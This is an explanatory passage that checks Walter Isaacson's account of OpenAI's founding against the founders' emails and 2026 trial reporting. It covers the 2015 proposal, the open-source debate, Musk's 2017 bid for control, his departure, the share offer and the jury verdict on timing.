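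The people involved also wanted different things from oversight. The *Book review* says Suleyman had pushed harder for the board than DeepMind's other leaders. Yet he said in a public talk that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", according to Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*. Musk cared about little besides existential risk, so a board with real power might have satisfied one of them and seemed useless to the other.

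The board never met again. Google didn't disclose who its members were, and its general AI Principles eventually replaced the board, according to tianpan.co. Hassabis has since said that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He may be right, but one meeting is too little to judge by, and he has an interest in believing this because he sold his company partly in return for such a board. The ban on military work weakened more slowly. By 2024 DeepMind researchers were circulating an open letter that cited the terms of the sale and opposed the company's military contracts.

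## How was OpenAI founded, and why did Musk leave?

Sam Altman proposed the lab to Musk, who agreed to the plan more than three weeks before Page called him a speciesist in Napa. Musk left in February 2018, after his co-founders had refused to give him control of a for-profit version of OpenAI or to join Tesla. The excerpt mentions only the dispute over Tesla.

The best evidence is in the founders' emails and texts, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects. Some come from court filings, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. The collection leaves out anything the founders settled by phone or in person.

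### Who approached whom

Sam Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk about AI on the evening of 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Isaacson instead presents Musk as the one who made the approach, writing that he warned Obama about AI that month, saw that Obama wouldn't act, and "then turned to Sam Altman".

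On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan for the lab. It would start with seven to ten researchers in a spare building in Mountain View, and five people would govern it: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, eBay's Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Musk meets Obama, according to Isaacson |
| 25 May | Altman proposes an AI lab to Musk |
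| 24 June | Musk agrees to Altman's plan |
| 18 July | Page calls Musk a speciesist in Napa |
| A few weeks later | Musk dines with Altman and several researchers, according to Metz and colleagues |
| 14 August | DeepMind's safety board meets |
| 22 November | Musk suggests announcing $1 billion in funding |
| 11 December | The founders announce OpenAI |

Musk and Altman may have talked about AI before 25 May. Altman's June email mentions a "regulation letter" that Musk evidently knew about, though they could have discussed it in the month between the two emails.

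The letter also makes Musk's account of the Obama meeting a little more plausible, because it shows that he was thinking about AI regulation around that time. The only other evidence for it is his word. Axios reports that he testified, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI", and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had good reason to challenge this. Isaacson doesn't give the day of the meeting, so it could have come before or after Altman's first email.

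Isaacson sets the founding at a small dinner in Palo Alto. Metz and colleagues place it at the Rosewood hotel in neighbouring Menlo Park, so they are probably describing the same dinner. Isaacson writes that Musk and Altman decided there to found a nonprofit lab, "which they named OpenAI". But they had already agreed on the outline in June, and they still hadn't chosen the name by late November, when Altman was calling the lab "YC AI" and Brockman told Musk that the others were "thinking about new names". The dinner may have mattered more for recruiting the researchers who came.

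Isaacson is more reliable on what the founders believed. He writes that they thought many competing AI systems would be safer than a few under corporate control, and that Musk wanted AI to extend the will of individuals. Altman's June plan also favoured "the distributed version of the future", and a draft announcement Musk wrote in December described AI as "an extension of all individual human wills".

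### Did Page's insult lead to OpenAI?

According to Reuters, Musk testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'." Roytburg reports that Musk was describing a meeting in 2015. If he meant the Napa argument, the dates don't fit his account, because he had agreed to Altman's plan 24 days before it.

Musk could reply that Page had already alarmed him in their late-night talks, which Isaacson dates from 2012, and may have used the word then. He could also say that "Agree on all" committed him to very little. Altman's plan asked him to help govern the lab and perhaps visit once a month, but didn't ask him for money. By 22 November he was telling Brockman that $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and that he would cover whatever part of a $1 billion commitment other donors didn't provide. The quarrel with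 Page may be part of the reason he had become much keener.

But that would explain only why Musk put so much into OpenAI. The proposal came from Altman, whom Page hadn't insulted.

Page's name does not appear in the emails, though some names are redacted. The emails show that the founders shared a fear of Google, particularly of DeepMind. In February 2016, when Brockman asked about salaries, Musk replied that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier, he had put the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" in the next two or three years at more than 10%. Sutskever and Brockman later told Musk that they too worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". This fits Brockman's testimony that Musk asked at an early dinner whether Hassabis was evil.

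Musk wrote these messages privately, years before he sued, so they are better evidence of his fear than his testimony is. They suggest he was at least as afraid of Hassabis as of Page.

### What Musk contributed

Musk testified that he came up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people, "taught them everything I know" and provided all the initial funding.

According to the emails, Altman came up with the idea, including the nonprofit. On 20 November 2015 Musk wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary for-profit company). In the same email he sensibly objected that paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddle their incentives. His draft of the announcement said OpenAI would be free from any "obligation to generate financial returns". In court he said that he could have started OpenAI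 as a for-profit and "specifically chose not to". *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when Savitt asked him about such emails, Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me".

Musk may well have come up with the name OpenAI. Brockman had asked him for suggestions, and the name first appears in the collected emails in Musk's draft of 8 December. Someone else could have thought of it in the two weeks between Brockman's request and that draft.

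Musk, Altman and Brockman all helped recruit Sutskever, though Musk's calls may have been decisive. Altman had listed Sutskever as a future board member by 20 November, but on the day of the launch Musk was still asking, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" Altman reported that Sutskever "just gave his word". Musk had offered to phone anyone who was wavering, and Brockman sent out the job offers. Musk testified that Google's founders fought to keep Sutskever, and Brockman's later remark about "the numbers they threw at Ilya" supports his account.

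Musk gave about $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million when OpenAI started. If that's true, Musk can't have provided all of the initial funding, and in a 2022 text to Altman he claimed only "almost all" of the first round. Altman, whom Musk was suing, still called him a "critical contributor".

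Bloomberg describes the $1 billion as Musk's pledge, but he had promised to make up any shortfall, so he didn't owe the full amount if others gave. Even so, he supplied less than 4% of the $1 billion, and Altman testified that Musk had "not come through on his promises".

### Was OpenAI meant to be open source?

Isaacson writes that OpenAI "would make its software open-source" so that many people could build on it. Musk also told the court that he wanted an open-source nonprofit as the opposite of Google. But the founders never promised one another to publish everything. Altman's June 2015 plan left them to decide "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. In November, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

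On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from a critic who thought that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

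Musk agreed to the same thing at least twice more, which matters because one word is weak evidence of a considered opinion. In March 2016 Brockman showed him a statement for *Wired* saying that giving away all of OpenAI's research might not be best in the longer term, and Musk replied, "Sounds good". In April 2018 Altman sent him a charter in which OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine".

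This doesn't mean that Musk approved of secrecy for profit, because Sutskever's argument was about safety. OpenAI would need a different argument for keeping its science secret from competitors. Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", which suggests that the founders' public enthusiasm for openness was partly a way to attract researchers.

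### The fight over control in 2017

According to Isaacson, Musk broke with OpenAI because he was determined to develop AI at his own companies. Isaacson leaves out the summer 2017 talks, in which Musk and the other founders lost much of their trust in one another.

By then they had concluded that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI's hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year, though he thought less than $10 billion would be enough to build AGI. Even a fraction of that would be a lot for a nonprofit to raise. After a meeting with Musk that month, Brockman noted that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August an OpenAI system beat top human players at the video game *Dota 2*, and Musk told the others that this was "the triggering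 event" for the next step.

OpenAI says that Musk then demanded majority equity, absolute control and the job of CEO. His own emails support much of this. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and two days later his wealth manager registered a company to serve as the new OpenAI.

The evidence for the size of Musk's stake is a text message saying he "sounded fairly non-negotiable" on holding between 50% and 60%. OpenAI attributes it to Shivon Zilis, a go-between, while *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* attributes it to Brockman. Brockman seems more likely, because Zilis was asking the questions in that exchange and the message answers one. Brockman was negotiating with Musk, so the message is weaker evidence if he wrote it, but Musk has conceded the main point.

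Musk testified that he initially wanted a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but that both would shrink as OpenAI took on shareholders. Ortutay reports that he compared this to Tesla, where his stake has fallen to about 15%. His September email partly supports this account, since in it he described a future board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have a quarter of the influence. But under the same proposal, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk would have had the right to appoint four directors, and any two of them could have blocked a new member, so his control of the board would have shrunk only if his own appointees allowed it.

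Altman testified that Musk wouldn't sign a contract promising to give up control. He also recalled the other founders asking what would happen to that control if Musk died. In Altman's paraphrase, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever his current intentions. Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He wrote that they could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", which Musk can fairly cite against him.

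The same letter also contained pointed questions for Altman about why the title of CEO mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation". OpenAI published the letter in full, but its timeline describes only Musk's demands. The Associated Press article *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes both men as vying to be CEO.

### Tesla and the departure

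Metz and colleagues, citing four people, write that Musk planned in late 2017 to take control of OpenAI and join it with Tesla. In an email on 31 January 2018, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI's timeline adds "unless we merged into Tesla", which overstates the email, since Musk also suggested a major expansion of OpenAI through donations.

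Musk was blunter the next day, when he forwarded a message in which Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, proposed that OpenAI use Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk added that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI says that its team didn't want to work at Tesla. Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February.

So Isaacson is right about the merger, and some evidence supports the motive he gives. In the January email, Musk said he could think of only two paths, expanding OpenAI and "a major expansion of Tesla AI". His stated reason was the need to compete with Google, but a merger would also have given him much of the control that his co-founders had refused him in September.

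Isaacson writes that Altman then became "president of the lab". In March 2019 Altman told Musk that he was becoming CEO of a new "capped-profit" company, with Brockman as chairman. Brockman is now president, so Isaacson may have mixed up their titles, or Altman may have been president for a while before becoming CEO. The company could raise money from investors, but it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

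Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance. After seeing the news coverage, Musk asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm".

### The offer of shares

Isaacson writes that Musk confronted Altman at Twitter in February 2023, having told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. Altman insisted that he held no shares himself and offered some to Musk, who declined them.

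They had much the same exchange by text four months earlier. On 23 October 2022 Musk wrote that he was "disturbed" by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and said that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the capped-profit company and would still be happy to give him some. Altman said he had no equity himself. Musk proposed meeting that week.

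The February meeting could still have happened as Isaacson describes it, with both men repeating what they had said earlier, or Isaacson may have moved part of the earlier exchange into it. Neither the published messages nor the reports of Musk's testimony show which happened. Both sides agree that Altman offered shares and Musk didn't take them.

OpenAI and Musk disagree about what the offer meant. OpenAI says it made the offer several times over the years, which would make it routine, but Musk testified that "it felt like a bribe". Reuters describes it as a chance to buy stock, which would be an unusual bribe unless the price was very low. Altman's assurance about his own shares also needs qualifying, because he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

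OpenAI says Musk formed xAI on 9 March 2023, weeks after the meeting Isaacson describes. Altman told the jury that he attributed Musk's attacks to "jealousy". Musk may have been jealous and also had a legitimate complaint about what happened to his donations.

### The verdict

Musk sued in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* reports that Savitt told the jury on the first day that Musk had sued too late. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors agreed after two hours of deliberation. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims.

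Fortune (2026) describes a three-year time limit for suing. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. Musk testified that he concluded only in late 2022 that his co-founders were betraying their promise, which would have been recent enough to meet the time limit. But Zilis had told him in spring 2018 that Altman was planning investments with a capped return, and Altman sent him the details in 2019.

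The verdict form shows that the jury answered only questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). So the court didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or whose account of the founding was true.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He had not yet filed the appeal. DW reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal might be tricky, because when the time limit ran out was a factual question and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.
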